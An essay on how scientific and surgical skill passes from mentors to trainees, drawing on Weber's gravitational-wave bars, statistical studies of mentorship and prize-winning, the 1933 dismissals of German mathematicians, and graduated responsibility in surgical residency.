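A visit isn't always necessary. Collins reports that in July 1999, weeks after the success in Glasgow, physicists in Australia mentioned in passing that they had repeated the Moscow measurement with a crystal hung from tungsten wire. He calls their replication independent, though it may have been less so than the word suggests, because the Moscow group also used tungsten and had published a book on its techniques. Even so, the Australian result is a counter-example to any claim that the measurement required a Russian in the room. An American group had also measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. Collins makes the narrower claim that anyone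 repeating a difficult measurement by the original method has to master the method, believe the result and know how hard it is to get, and that a visit is a good way to achieve all of this.

### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

The Glasgow physicists could argue about threads and grease, but a high reading would show that they had succeeded. Some years earlier, physicists trying to detect the gravitational waves themselves had no such reading to aim for.

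In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber began reporting that he had detected gravitational waves. His detectors were large aluminium bars, which a passing wave would set vibrating very slightly. To exclude local disturbances, he looked for simultaneous pulses in two bars far apart. Allan Franklin writes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) that Weber was finding waves about a thousand times more often than calculations from Einstein's theory suggested. One physicist, in remarks reproduced by Cardiff University, thought that either gravitational radiation had some startling new aspect or Weber was seeing something else. Six other experiments detected no waves.

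Collins (2016) recalls in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* that he interviewed eight scientists in 1972, at the peak of the controversy, and another fourteen in 1975 and 1976. He developed the idea of the experimenter's regress from these interviews.

Suppose a physicist builds a bar like Weber's to find out whether gravitational waves as strong as those he reported are reaching the Earth, and she records nothing unusual. Her result is evidence against such waves only if the bar is good enough to register them. She can't test the bar by checking whether it gives the right result, because the right result is a signal if the waves are there and silence if they aren't, and she doesn't yet know which is the case. A physicist who does record pulses has the same problem. Random noise will sometimes cross any threshold she sets, so she can't tell whether her detector is good or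 just noisy unless she already knows whether there are waves to detect.

Nobody building a TEA laser got caught in this circle, because everyone agreed on what a working laser should do. The sapphire group came close to it briefly in January 1999, when a reading of 2×10⁷ could have meant a poor crystal or poor technique. They got out of it when they obtained a high reading, which was hard to explain as a mistake. No reading from the bars could help in the same way, because a fault could produce a false signal or hide a real one.

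Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, says that the dispute over Weber's results closed around 1975 because scientists began to publish forthright negative interpretations of essentially ambivalent results. A bar that detected nothing could mean that there were no waves, or that the experimenter lacked skill. Richard Garwin, one of Weber's critics, was the first to state unambiguously in print that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to encourage others. A much later chapter by Franklin and Collins includes Collins's observation that other physicists in the field had criticized all but one of the six attempts to repeat Weber's work.

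### Can calibration break the circle?

Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks the physicists had better reasons than this. He and Slobodan Perovic describe several ways to support an experimental result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). An important one is calibration, which means testing the apparatus on something already understood. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the well-known pattern of light from hydrogen. If it doesn't, nobody should trust its results for an unknown substance.

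Weber's critics did something similar. According to Franklin, they put acoustic pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method of analysis. The calibration let them test a detector without first deciding whether gravitational waves existed.

Weber replied that real waves might produce longer pulses than expected, and that his method of analysis was better at finding long ones. His critics then used his method on their own data, looked for long pulses and still found nothing. Weber also suggested that his bars might somehow store energy and release it when a wave passed, which would make them more sensitive than anyone supposed. To test this, Ronald Drever and colleagues spent two months feeding a bar pulses just too small to detect, but the bar amplified none of them.

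The critics also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work, and they found serious faults in Weber's. A programming error had generated false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two sets of data recorded four hours apart. This is particularly damaging because a single wave could not have caused them, so they suggest that his method could find coincidences where there were none.

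Collins (1985) answers in *Changing Order* that calibration need not have ended the argument, because people could dispute whether an artificial pulse behaves like a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer by refusing to accept the calibration. Collins also says that Franklin misunderstood him and that he never claimed Weber's critics were irrational or replication is impossible. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the stand-in signal is a fair test.

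Collins is right that Weber could always have found another objection. But each objection had consequences that other people could check, and several of those checks went against Weber. By 1975 he needed several separate excuses to be true at once. Franklin therefore has the better account of why physicists were justified in rejecting Weber's claim by then. It is less clear that they could have been so confident in 1972, when Collins began his interviews, because Drever's group didn't publish its test until 1973, and Garwin and James Levine didn't publish their results until 1974.

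Collins and Franklin also worked from different evidence. Collins talked to physicists while they were still unsure, whereas Franklin relied mainly on published papers, which physicists write after they have decided what they think. In their joint chapter, they agree that social factors play some part in the acceptance of scientific results, and describe their remaining disagreement as an ordinary one between historians about methods and what particular people intended. Almassi (2009), in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, takes a position between them, arguing that the experiments alone may not have forced a resolution, but that physicists also had reasons to find some experimenters more credible than others.

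Another response is that the regress isn't specific to experiments. According to *The experimenters' regress* (2002), the debate repeats the ancient philosophical argument about scepticism. That may be true, but a general sceptical argument would apply to lasers as much as to Weber's bars, yet it caused the laser builders no trouble. For someone deciding whom to learn from, the practical question is how many independent checks a field has and how soon they produce results.

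### What a student would have learned from Weber

A student who visited Weber's laboratory in 1970 would have met the pioneer of the field and seen him go back to his data again and again. By watching him, she could have learned how to hang a bar, reduce the noise and choose a threshold. She would probably have come home believing that he had detected gravitational waves. A student who visited one of his critics a few years later could have come home just as sure that a good detector registers no waves.

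Some of Weber's habits may have been bad. Franklin and Collins quote an anonymous critic who said that Weber would try twelve ways of processing the data and twenty thresholds until a peak appeared. A single test has a 0.27% probability of producing a deviation of at least three standard deviations by chance. If the 240 combinations were independent tests, the probability of at least one such deviation would be about 48%. The real figure is lower because tests on the same data overlap, but it could still be unacceptably high.

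The critic hadn't seen Weber do this, and Weber denied that he tuned his thresholds to get a better result. Franklin reports that Weber later presented data in which the excess of coincidences persisted across a wide range of thresholds. Weber also said that he had stopped handling the data directly in 1972 to guard against bias. Collins has suggested that, if Weber did have the habit, he may have acquired it on a submarine chaser in the Second World War. Searching for a signal by every available means made sense there, because a false alarm wasted a few depth charges but a missed submarine could kill everyone on board.

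This would have looked much like Checkhov's patience to a student at the next bench, since both men kept making adjustments and refused to accept a disappointing result. The habit was sound in Glasgow because mistakes there made the result look worse, but with Weber's bars mistakes could also make it look better. A student could not have learned this difference by imitation, because she would have had to understand in which direction errors could push each result.

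Trust is no more reliable as a guide. Until June 1999, the Glasgow group might have had much the same experience if the Russians had been honestly mistaken. Their hosts were careful and impressive, but the group never saw the result, and there was an explanation when the sapphire performed poorly. The high reading eventually showed that the Russians' confidence was justified, which the visits had not done. Where the regress holds, as it may in parts of alignment research, an apprentice can pick up a mentor's confidence and habits without ever getting a result that shows whether they are justified.

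A student can still learn how to check a result, for example by feeding known pulses into a bar or swapping data with a rival group, and these skills would have been useful whether or not Weber was right. A field can also escape the regress. After physicists accepted a detection of gravitational waves, Collins (2016) wrote in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that it would now be possible to judge the competence of experiments by their outcomes. Students who join the field today can therefore find out whether they have learned to detect a wave, which nobody who trained with Weber could have done.

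## Do scientists trained by strong mentors do better work?

Collins followed too few laboratories to tell whether scientists with strong mentors usually do better work than they would have done with weaker ones. Other researchers have tried to find out by studying the careers of hundreds or thousands of scientists. These researchers can't see what happened in the laboratory, and most of them measure good work by prizes, citations or jobs, all of which depend on what other scientists think.

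### Laureates who trained under laureates

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. She also examined the careers of 92 laureates who had done their prize-winning research there. Of these, 48 had worked under another laureate as students or junior colleagues. The physicist Ernest Rutherford alone had mentored eleven future laureates.

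The laureates told Zuckerman that facts and techniques were the least important things they had learned from their masters. It mattered more that they had learned how much to demand of their own work and gained a sense of which problems were important. This is close to what alignment researchers call taste, so the interviews are some of the most relevant evidence that people can pick it up from a mentor. But these were successful people looking back over decades. Zuckerman did not interview the scientists who had worked for the same masters and achieved little, and some of them might have described the same lessons.

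The figure of 48 out of 92 also needs to be compared with the share of equally promising scientists who trained under a laureate. If that share was one in ten, the winners' odds of having had a laureate as a mentor were about ten times as high. If it was one in three, because laureates ran large laboratories at the universities where promising students went anyway, the winners' odds were only about twice as high.

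Most of the laureates had chosen their mentors carefully, and each pair generally worked together before either had won a prize, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (2017). So the students weren't simply choosing mentors who had already won. But a student who can recognize a future laureate may already have good judgment, since choosing a mentor takes much the same skill as choosing a research problem.

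A more recent statistic is probably weaker evidence than Zuckerman's, though it sounds stronger. *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* (Hoel, 2024) reports an analysis in *Nature* which found that 702 of 736 prize-winning researchers belong to a single academic family, linked by who mentored whom. But academic family trees merge quickly. If every scientist had two mentors, each would have 1,024 lines of descent going back ten generations. So many scientists who never won a prize probably belong to the same family.

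### Mentors who looked alike on paper

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to supply the comparison Zuckerman lacked. They collected records on 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, including discipline, gender, university rank, and numbers of papers, citations, coauthors and students. Where a measure changed over time, they matched it year by year. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize.

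The researchers counted a future winner's protégés only if they had graduated before the prize, because a prize attracts better applicants and can make employers think more highly of anyone from the winner's laboratory. They argue that students would have seen little difference between the matched mentors before the prize, so each mentor should have attracted students of about the same ability. But the future winner already had the skill that would later win the prize, and could pass it on.

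Protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. They were 5.4 times as likely to become "superstars", the researchers' term for scientists who have done both and are among the most cited quarter of their field. The ratios for prizes and the Academy hardly changed when the researchers counted only protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize.

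These raw ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes, 1.4 for the Academy and 1.5 for superstardom when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many students the mentor had. The reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes. The other two intervals begin at almost exactly 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. The adjustment may go too far, because it controls for the protégé's own citations, which a good mentor might have helped to raise. Even so, the result for prizes is much more secure than the other two.

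Students may have recognized the future winners' skill even though it was missing from the publication records. Students also hear who has good ideas, and Zuckerman's laureates apparently chose good mentors before those mentors had won any prize. Ma and colleagues reasonably reply that the two groups of protégés got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and that a sample of them had similar IQ scores. The future winners' protégés even started more slowly, with about 28 citations a year against 37, and overtook the others only about ten years after graduating. If the future winners had attracted obviously better students, those students would probably have started faster.

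Ma and colleagues think the rise comes late because important work takes time to gain recognition. But the mentor may also have won the prize in the meantime and become a more influential supporter. Limiting the sample to students who graduated ten years before the prize doesn't rule this out, because a prizewinner can nominate a former student at any time.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This counts against the idea that they succeeded by inheriting a fashionable topic. But longer careers could explain some of the pattern, because they leave more time to move to new topics and to publish without the mentor. A scientist who writes six papers with her mentor and two without him before leaving research has written 75% of her papers with him. If she stays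 and writes 200 papers in total, those six are 3%. Ma and colleagues don't list the protégé's total number of papers among their adjustments, so independence may be partly a result of success.

Ma and colleagues did not measure tacit knowledge. They infer it from the pattern, reasoning that a skill such as choosing problems could be useful on a topic the mentor never studied. They call this "a possible account" and ask other researchers to measure the knowledge directly. Brian Uzzi has sounded more confident in interviews. He told Chemistry World that a researcher with such a mentor "doubled or quadrupled" the chance of a superstar career, and he told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that mentees should use their mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work. The data are compatible with that advice, but also with mentors mostly supplying confidence, hard-working colleagues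 or good recommendation letters.

### People a few years ahead

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, came closer to measuring what students had learned. They recruited 336 students who began doctorates in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014, and followed them for four years. Each year the students submitted a piece of scientific writing that nobody else had edited. Two blind raters scored each piece on twelve skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, using proper controls, and identifying other explanations for a result.

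The junior researcher with the probe needed several of these skills when she wondered whether it was detecting false statements or just longer ones. The raters had no measure of skill at the bench, and they couldn't tell from the quality of a student's scientific writing whether the student had chosen a problem worth solving. Still, the scores depend much less on a mentor's reputation than prizes do.

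The researchers also asked the students which members of their laboratories took part in various activities. Only about a third of the students improved steadily over the four years. Students whose postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate but don't yet have a permanent post) joined laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of being in that group. Having active senior students in the laboratory also predicted improvement from one year to the next, but nothing the students reported about their supervisors did.

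Feldon and colleagues describe students as over four times "as likely" to improve, an easy misreading of an odds ratio. If 20% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs stay out of discussions, multiplying the odds by 4.2 would raise this to about 51%, roughly two and a half times the probability. That would still be a large effect, but its true size is very uncertain, as the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.6 to 11.1.

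The year-to-year results are less reliable. Between the third and fourth years, only 7% of the 297 students analysed, or about 20 people, made what the researchers counted as a positive move, which included staying in the top group. By the fourth year, 57% of the writing scores were missing. The researchers corrected for testing 78 possible predictors, but a few laboratories could still have had a large influence on the result.

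Feldon and colleagues suggest that postdocs matter more than the supervisor because laboratories have grown and supervisors spend less time with students, while postdocs are there every day. In their interviews, students often described postdocs giving them hands-on instruction and feedback. In another study, *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, 26 of 32 students said they got their technical knowledge mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

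The survey may also have failed to detect what supervisors contribute. If nearly every supervisor takes part in laboratory discussions, there are almost no inactive supervisors to compare them with. A supervisor may also choose the postdocs and create a laboratory in which people talk, and her contribution would then appear in the data as the postdocs' contribution. The study is decent evidence that newcomers learn from people only a few years ahead of them, but much weaker evidence that supervisors don't matter.

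Having postdocs in the laboratory predicted improvement only when they were active. This makes it harder to explain the result by saying that rich laboratories have both more postdocs and better students. But the result could still arise because able students seek out lively laboratories.

### Two different mentors

A trainee can also learn from two mentors in succession. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoc. They measured how similar the trainees' and mentors' work was by comparing the words in the abstracts of papers each person had written without the others. Trainees were more likely to continue in academic research when their two mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their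 own work resembled that of both. For example, someone might learn to record from neurons with one mentor and to build statistical models with another, then use the models on the recordings.

In Liénard and colleagues' full statistical model, it still mattered that the mentors differed from each other and that the trainee's work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that protégés do best away from their mentor's topics, but the two studies measure different kinds of success. Liénard and colleagues count a trainee as successful if she later trains at least one researcher, which is a sign that she has her own laboratory. Continuing a mentor's line of work may help a young scientist get a laboratory, even if leaving it would give her a better chance of winning prizes.

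Training others is a poor measure of a scientist's judgment, since a scientist can run a large laboratory that produces mediocre work. The data also come from a website filled in by volunteers, who may be more likely to record the students of well-known people.

Liénard and colleagues tested two rival explanations for trainees' success, a move to a more prestigious mentor and a move into a more thriving subfield. Neither improved the model's predictions. But trainees who can combine two unlike subjects may be unusually able, and might have done well even with two similar mentors. The researchers couldn't rule this out without a separate measure of ability.

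### Who chooses whom

The same difficulty affects all these studies. Good students choose good mentors, and good mentors can take their pick of applicants. Even if mentors taught nothing, the best mentors would have the most successful students. (Fellowships that select their alignment researchers create the same problem for anyone trying to evaluate them.)

In *Fast Track or Failure*, Van Ours and Ridder found that doctoral students in economics at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if their supervisor published a lot. This seemed to be because such supervisors attracted and selected better students. There was no evidence that these supervisors improved a student's chances in any other way.

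In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) followed about 8,000 people with doctorates in economics or related subjects from eight leading American universities. Students whose advisers published a lot tended to publish more themselves. The researchers then asked whether a school's graduates as a whole did better when it employed more such advisers.

An example shows why this is a better test. Suppose a school has twenty students, five of whom will publish well no matter who advises them. A famous economist arrives, and all five choose her. All of her students succeed and nobody else's do, so she looks like a superb mentor. But the school still has only the five successful graduates it would have had without her. If she had improved her students' work, the total should have risen.

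At the school level, Angrist and Diederichs found much weaker evidence that advisers improve their students' results. The evidence was strongest for the adviser's own research output. There may still be an effect, because eight schools provide far less information than 8,000 students, and excellent departments may differ little from one another. But the finding is a good reason to distrust the large ratios from comparing individual mentors.

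Talent doesn't guarantee research output either. Angrist and Diederichs cite earlier work showing that half the graduates of elite economics programmes publish almost nothing in the six years after their degree, even though famous researchers selected and advised them.

An adviser can also help a student's career without improving her research. In *Adviser Connectedness and Placement Outcomes in the Economics Job Market*, Rose and Shekhar (2023) found that when an adviser became better connected because her coauthors did, her students got jobs at better-ranked institutions. The adviser's own judgment presumably hadn't improved, so connections probably matter by themselves. If a study measures success by first jobs, it is fair to count this benefit as an effect of mentoring, but it isn't evidence that the student learned to choose problems.

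### The dismissals of 1933

Assigning students to mentors at random would be the cleanest way to deal with selection, but Ma and colleagues consider this impossible because it could harm students' careers. The economist Fabian Waldinger found a historical event that changed which professors students had, for reasons unrelated to the students.

In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that it used to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, including the universities. German universities lost 18% of their mathematics professors within two years, according to *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010). The dismissed professors, who included John von Neumann and Richard Courant, had produced 47% of the profession's work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians and Berlin five of thirteen, while many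 other departments lost none.

Waldinger followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' work from before the dismissals. He then compared the change in students' results after 1933 in departments that had lost professors with the change in departments that had not. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract the best students, and of policies that applied to every university.

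He estimates that raising a department's quality by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish her dissertation in a top journal, which 24% of all students did. It also made her 10 points more likely to become a full professor, which 19% did, and added 6.3 lifetime citations, where the average was 11. These effects are large and much harder to explain by selection than the results from ordinary careers.

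Some selection bias could remain, because German students changed university about once on average, and an able student could have left Göttingen when hardly anyone was there to supervise her. Upheaval could also explain the result, since losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation is bad for anyone. But the dismissals didn't lower quality everywhere. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematicians, and its department's average quality rose because the remaining professors had more citations than those dismissed. Waldinger also took account of the number of students per professor, so his estimate doesn't just compare departments that lost people with departments that didn't.

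The study can't separate the different ways good professors help students. Someone who wrote a dissertation at Göttingen in 1931 had supervision, lectures, seminars and talented fellow students, and later perhaps a recommendation letter from Courant. The study measures quality as a department average, so it doesn't estimate what one mentor contributes. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students whose careers suffered most had been working with highly cited professors. This suggests that the individual supervisor mattered, but these students had also lost their most influential supporter.

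Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, found by contrast that the quality of the local department had no effect on how much established professors produced, although the quality of their coauthors did. Perhaps professors already had the judgment that students were still learning from the people around them. The paper's own explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university, which could mean that they lack teachers, introductions or both.

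The lifetime citations are a reason to think that the students' success didn't come only from introductions. A letter from a famous professor can get someone a job, but it can't easily make other mathematicians use her theorem thirty years later. The job does give her time to prove theorems, though, so even lifetime citations reflect opportunity as well as training.

Waldinger's result and the weak school-level evidence from economics may both be right. The eight American schools had many strong researchers throughout, so one more or one fewer may have made little difference to what a student could learn, whereas Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians at once. Having some good researchers nearby may matter much more to a newcomer than having the best one as her supervisor. But Waldinger's evidence comes from mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without trusting the person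 who trained its author.

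## How does surgical residency hand over responsibility?

The studies of scientific careers suggest that good mentors help their students, but they don't describe what a good mentor does day to day. Surgeons have been more explicit about this. Beginners in surgery can't learn by trial and error, as some laser builders did, because a wrong guess may kill the patient, and they can't learn to operate just by watching. Surgeons therefore rely on graduated responsibility, in which the supervisor hands over decisions and actions step by step as the trainee proves able.

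In the United States, most of the transfer of responsibility happens during residency, the years of paid hospital work that follow medical school. A surgical resident is already a doctor, but an attending surgeon, who has finished training, supervises her and remains responsible for the patient.

### Halsted's pyramid

American surgical residency began with William Halsted, the first surgeon-in-chief of the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. In *The Training of the Surgeon*, a speech at Yale, Halsted (1904) described how knowledge of surgery was once separate from its practice. Until the late eighteenth century, physicians had the academic learning and surgeons trained as apprentices in barber shops. When German universities first created chairs of surgery, the physicians who taught it thought it beneath them to operate. Albrecht von Haller lectured on surgery for years in Bern, reportedly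 without ever operating on a person. He resembled the intermediaries in Collins's study who had all the details of a laser but had never built one.

Halsted borrowed from the German clinics of his day, where assistants rose through a hierarchy. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *History* quotes his call for a system that would produce "surgeons of the highest type". His system was highly selective. According to the American College of Surgeons, eight interns started each year, each guaranteed one year's work. Four of them advanced, and only one became chief resident, for an indefinite period. Halsted alone decided who moved up and when a resident was ready to leave. If a chief resident stayed longer than a year, fewer than one intern in eight could reach the top.

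Liaw (2025), in *The Training of the Surgeon*, an essay named after Halsted's speech, describes the chief resident as effectively independent. Halsted was addicted to cocaine and later to morphine, and he was often away from the hospital, which left senior residents to do much of his work. Some of the independence that later surgeons admired may therefore have come from his absences rather than by design. But the German clinics also gave senior assistants authority, so it's hard to know how much his absences mattered.

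Halsted's seventeen residents included future pioneers of neurosurgery and urology, and many went on to run departments elsewhere, according to an article in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. Their success is weaker evidence for his training than it seems, because he had picked them from a much larger group and let the others go. The laureates' students were weak evidence for their mentors for the same reason.

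Few hospitals copied the pyramid. Sealy (1999), in *Halsted is dead*, writes that the founders of the American Board of Surgery, which has certified surgeons since 1937, instead adopted three of Halsted's aims: knowledge of the basic sciences, research, and graduated responsibility for patients. Sealy and Liaw both think surgeons have since let much of the graduated responsibility disappear.

### Five years and 850 operations

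A resident no longer depends on one man's opinion to finish. The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) requires at least five years of residency and 850 operations as surgeon, with at least 200 in the final year. That is three or four operations a week. She must have taken part in 250 by the start of her third year, but may count some in which she only assisted. By the end she must also have done 25 as a teaching assistant, guiding a more junior resident through the operation.

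A surgical resident must serve as a chief resident for 48 weeks of her last two years. The certifying board defines this as having ultimate clinical responsibility for patients under the supervision of the teaching staff. The chief resident decides what should happen, but an attending surgeon can overrule her. The board won't certify anyone who hasn't made independent decisions in this way, however many years she has trained.

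Operations are easier to count than decisions. To assess a resident's judgment, the board relies on her programme director, who must vouch for it, and on an oral examination that follows a written one of about 300 questions. Even the count of operations doesn't show how independently she worked, because she may record an operation as her own although an attending surgeon stood across the table and helped throughout.

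### The gallbladder, from watching to teaching

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Stones can form in it and cause severe pain or infection, which surgeons usually treat by removing the gallbladder. They do this laparoscopically, working through a few small cuts with a camera and long instruments.

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas and has an assistant hold the gallbladder up. She clears away the fat and tissue around the duct and artery that run into it, closes both with clips and cuts them. She then peels the gallbladder off the liver and removes it in a bag. She could injure the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, because it lies close by and can look like the small duct she means to cut. *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents* calls this injury uncommon but potentially devastating,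 and gives it as a reason to structure training in the operation.

Surgical educators describe a resident's progress with the Zwisch scale, named after the surgeon Jay Zwischenberger. It records how much help the attending surgeon gave during the critical part of an operation. *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration and assessment of performance* lists the four levels as show and tell, active help, passive help and supervision only.

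At the first level, the attending surgeon operates and explains what he is doing. The resident watches, and soon she holds the camera. This teaches her to anticipate where the surgeon will go next, because she has to keep the instruments in view. Trainees spend a lot of time in such supporting roles. At the hospital described in *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*, ten trainees took part in 4,240 operations, as the main surgeon in 18% and as the first assistant in another 21%.

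Next the resident does parts of the operation, though not necessarily in order. An attending surgeon may let her peel the gallbladder off the liver, which comes near the end, long before he lets her clear the tissue around the duct. When she starts on that dangerous part, he gives active help by pulling the gallbladder in the direction that exposes the right layer of tissue and telling her where to cut. He is making most of the decisions through the way he holds the gallbladder, even though an onlooker would see the resident operating.

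With passive help, the resident leads the operation. She decides what to do next and tells the supervising surgeon where to pull, and he advises her if she runs into trouble. At the last level, supervision only, he offers no advice unless she asks or the patient is at risk. By then, a junior resident may be assisting her. In a teaching case, the senior resident gives the junior resident active help, and has to show the junior the right layer without taking over.

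These levels only loosely match years of training. A resident who needs only supervision to remove a gallbladder in a straightforward case may need active help when it is badly inflamed, and the attending surgeon can take back control partway through an operation. Adjusting supervision in this way can keep patients reasonably safe while residents are still learning.

Attending surgeons and residents don't always agree about how much help the resident had. In *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, an analysis of chief residents' operations on the stomach and oesophagus, attending surgeons judged that the resident had meaningful autonomy in 46.2% of evaluations, while residents thought so in only 38.5%. Perhaps an attending surgeon who has helped in hundreds of operations no longer notices when he pulls the tissue into place for the resident, but the resident does. This would be an example of what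 Collins calls unrecognized knowledge, though residents may simply be modest.

The Zwisch scale measures how much help an attending surgeon gives a resident. An attending might give little help because the resident is excellent, the case is easy or the attending is careless. Surgeons who use the scale therefore rate the resident's performance separately, from "critical deficiency" to "exceptional".

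### Deciding when to cut

A resident can practise much of the manual work away from patients. She can learn to pass a needle between two long instruments in a plastic box, where she sees at once if she drops it. But several of the decisions that determine how the patient fares depend little on manual skill.

She has to judge whether to operate at all. Many people have gallstones that never trouble them, and others have stones but their pain comes from something else, such as a stomach ulcer. If she removes a gallbladder unnecessarily, the operation may go perfectly and the patient may recover well, and she won't see anything in the operating room that shows she made a mistake.

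During gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to know when to slow down. Surgeons have a written rule for the most dangerous moment. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should clear the area until she can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder and has freed its lower part from the liver. The rule is useful, but she still has to judge whether her view is good enough to satisfy it. As Yu argued, drawing on Polanyi, someone who applies a rule must first interpret it.

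Surgeons injure the bile duct in laparoscopic operations much more often by misreading the anatomy than through clumsiness. In 2003, Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed 252 of these injuries and concluded that the primary cause in 97% of cases was a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistook one structure for another. They found faults of technical skill in only 3%. They already knew that each operation had ended in an injury, so they may have found illusions too readily, but misjudgment would still be the main problem even if they had overcounted considerably.

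If inflammation hides the anatomy during a gallbladder operation, the resident has to change the plan or call for help. She can X-ray the bile ducts, remove only part of the gallbladder, open the abdomen or ask a colleague to look. Each option has drawbacks, and after an hour of careful work she may be reluctant to admit that she is lost. The attending surgeon also learns about her judgment from when she calls. She has to call early enough that he can safely leave the room, but not so often that he still makes all the decisions.

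Supervisors hand over some of these decisions outside the operating room. A junior resident who sees a patient with stomach pain at night will typically examine him, decide what she would do and then call someone more senior, who agrees or corrects her. The patient comes to no harm if she is wrong. She has to commit to a plan before she hears the answer, so both find out where their judgments differ, though not necessarily whether the supervisor was right.

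### Recording trust

A surgeon who leaves a resident alone with a patient has decided to trust her with part of the work, but for most of the history of residency nobody wrote these decisions down. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organizing assessment around them by dividing a profession into entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. *An update on current EPAs in graduate medical education* describes EPAs as observable, measurable pieces of professional work that a supervisor can entrust to someone sufficiently competent.

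An EPA is a task that a resident performs, rather than a personal quality. In slides from the American Board of Surgery (2023), one EPA is managing a patient with gallbladder disease, which draws on medical knowledge, communication and patient care. Assessors decide every week how closely a resident should be supervised with the next gallbladder patient, whereas to score her communication out of five they must work out what a three means.

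Entrustment is a supervisor's decision that a trainee may do a named task with a stated amount of supervision. The board's scale has four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready. A Zwisch rating describes the help a resident received in one operation, but entrustment also applies to later cases, so the supervisor accepts a risk on behalf of patients he hasn't met. Karen Brasel, who directs a surgical residency, told ACS Clinical Congress News that EPAs would "add trust to the assessment conversation".

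A supervisor can't base this trust on results alone. Suppose surgeons injure the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations. A resident with ten times that rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing 100 operations without an injury. Most attending surgeons have to decide whether to trust a resident after watching her do far fewer than 100, so they have to go by how she works: whether she waits for a clear view, notices when something looks odd and says so.

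The American Board of Surgery piloted entrustable professional activities (EPAs) between 2018 and 2020. *Validity of Entrustable Professional Activities in a National Sample of General Surgery* (Montgomery, Mellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, which covered five common conditions at 28 programmes. In July 2023 the board extended EPAs to general surgery residencies across the country, and its *EPAs for General Surgery* now lists 18 of them. After a case, the attending surgeon or the resident fills in a short form called a microassessment. The board had collected over 525,000 of these by October 2025, according to its *SAGES 2025 ABS Update* (2025).

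The assessments are unevenly spread. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) reports 134,894 from 349 programmes in the first year, with between 1 and 1,525 from each institution. Gallbladder disease had the most, with 10,770, while severe pancreatitis had 131. Some of this difference reflects how common the conditions are. But 69% of the assessments covered what happened during an operation and only 23% covered care outside it, where surgeons usually decide whether to operate. The board is therefore collecting much less information about how residents make that decision than about how they operate.

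Ratings rise with experience. In *The Path to Independence*, Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of forms for 9,966 residents. By the third year of training, 52.5% of the residents assessed on gallbladder operations had an average rating of indirect supervision or better. More than half reached that level in the second year for soft tissue infections, but not until the fourth for colon disease and groin hernias. Diaconescu and colleagues hope programmes will use such figures to spot residents who are falling behind.

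The data may be too limited to show that. Two years of records can't follow anyone through a five-year residency, so the figures mostly compare different people at different stages. Each resident had only about 19 forms, spread over 18 activities. Attending surgeons also know which year a resident is in, and may rate a fourth-year resident higher partly because they expect her to be better. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback Differ by Resident and Attending*, which used records from 54 programmes, found that the autonomy residents get also varies with their own gender and the attending surgeon's.

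So far the board has not required any particular level of trust. Residents who apply for the written examination in 2028 will have to submit a profile of their assessments. In 2029, applicants will need at least one microassessment for every phase of every EPA. The board plans to start setting standards in February 2027, which may determine the levels it requires from 2030.

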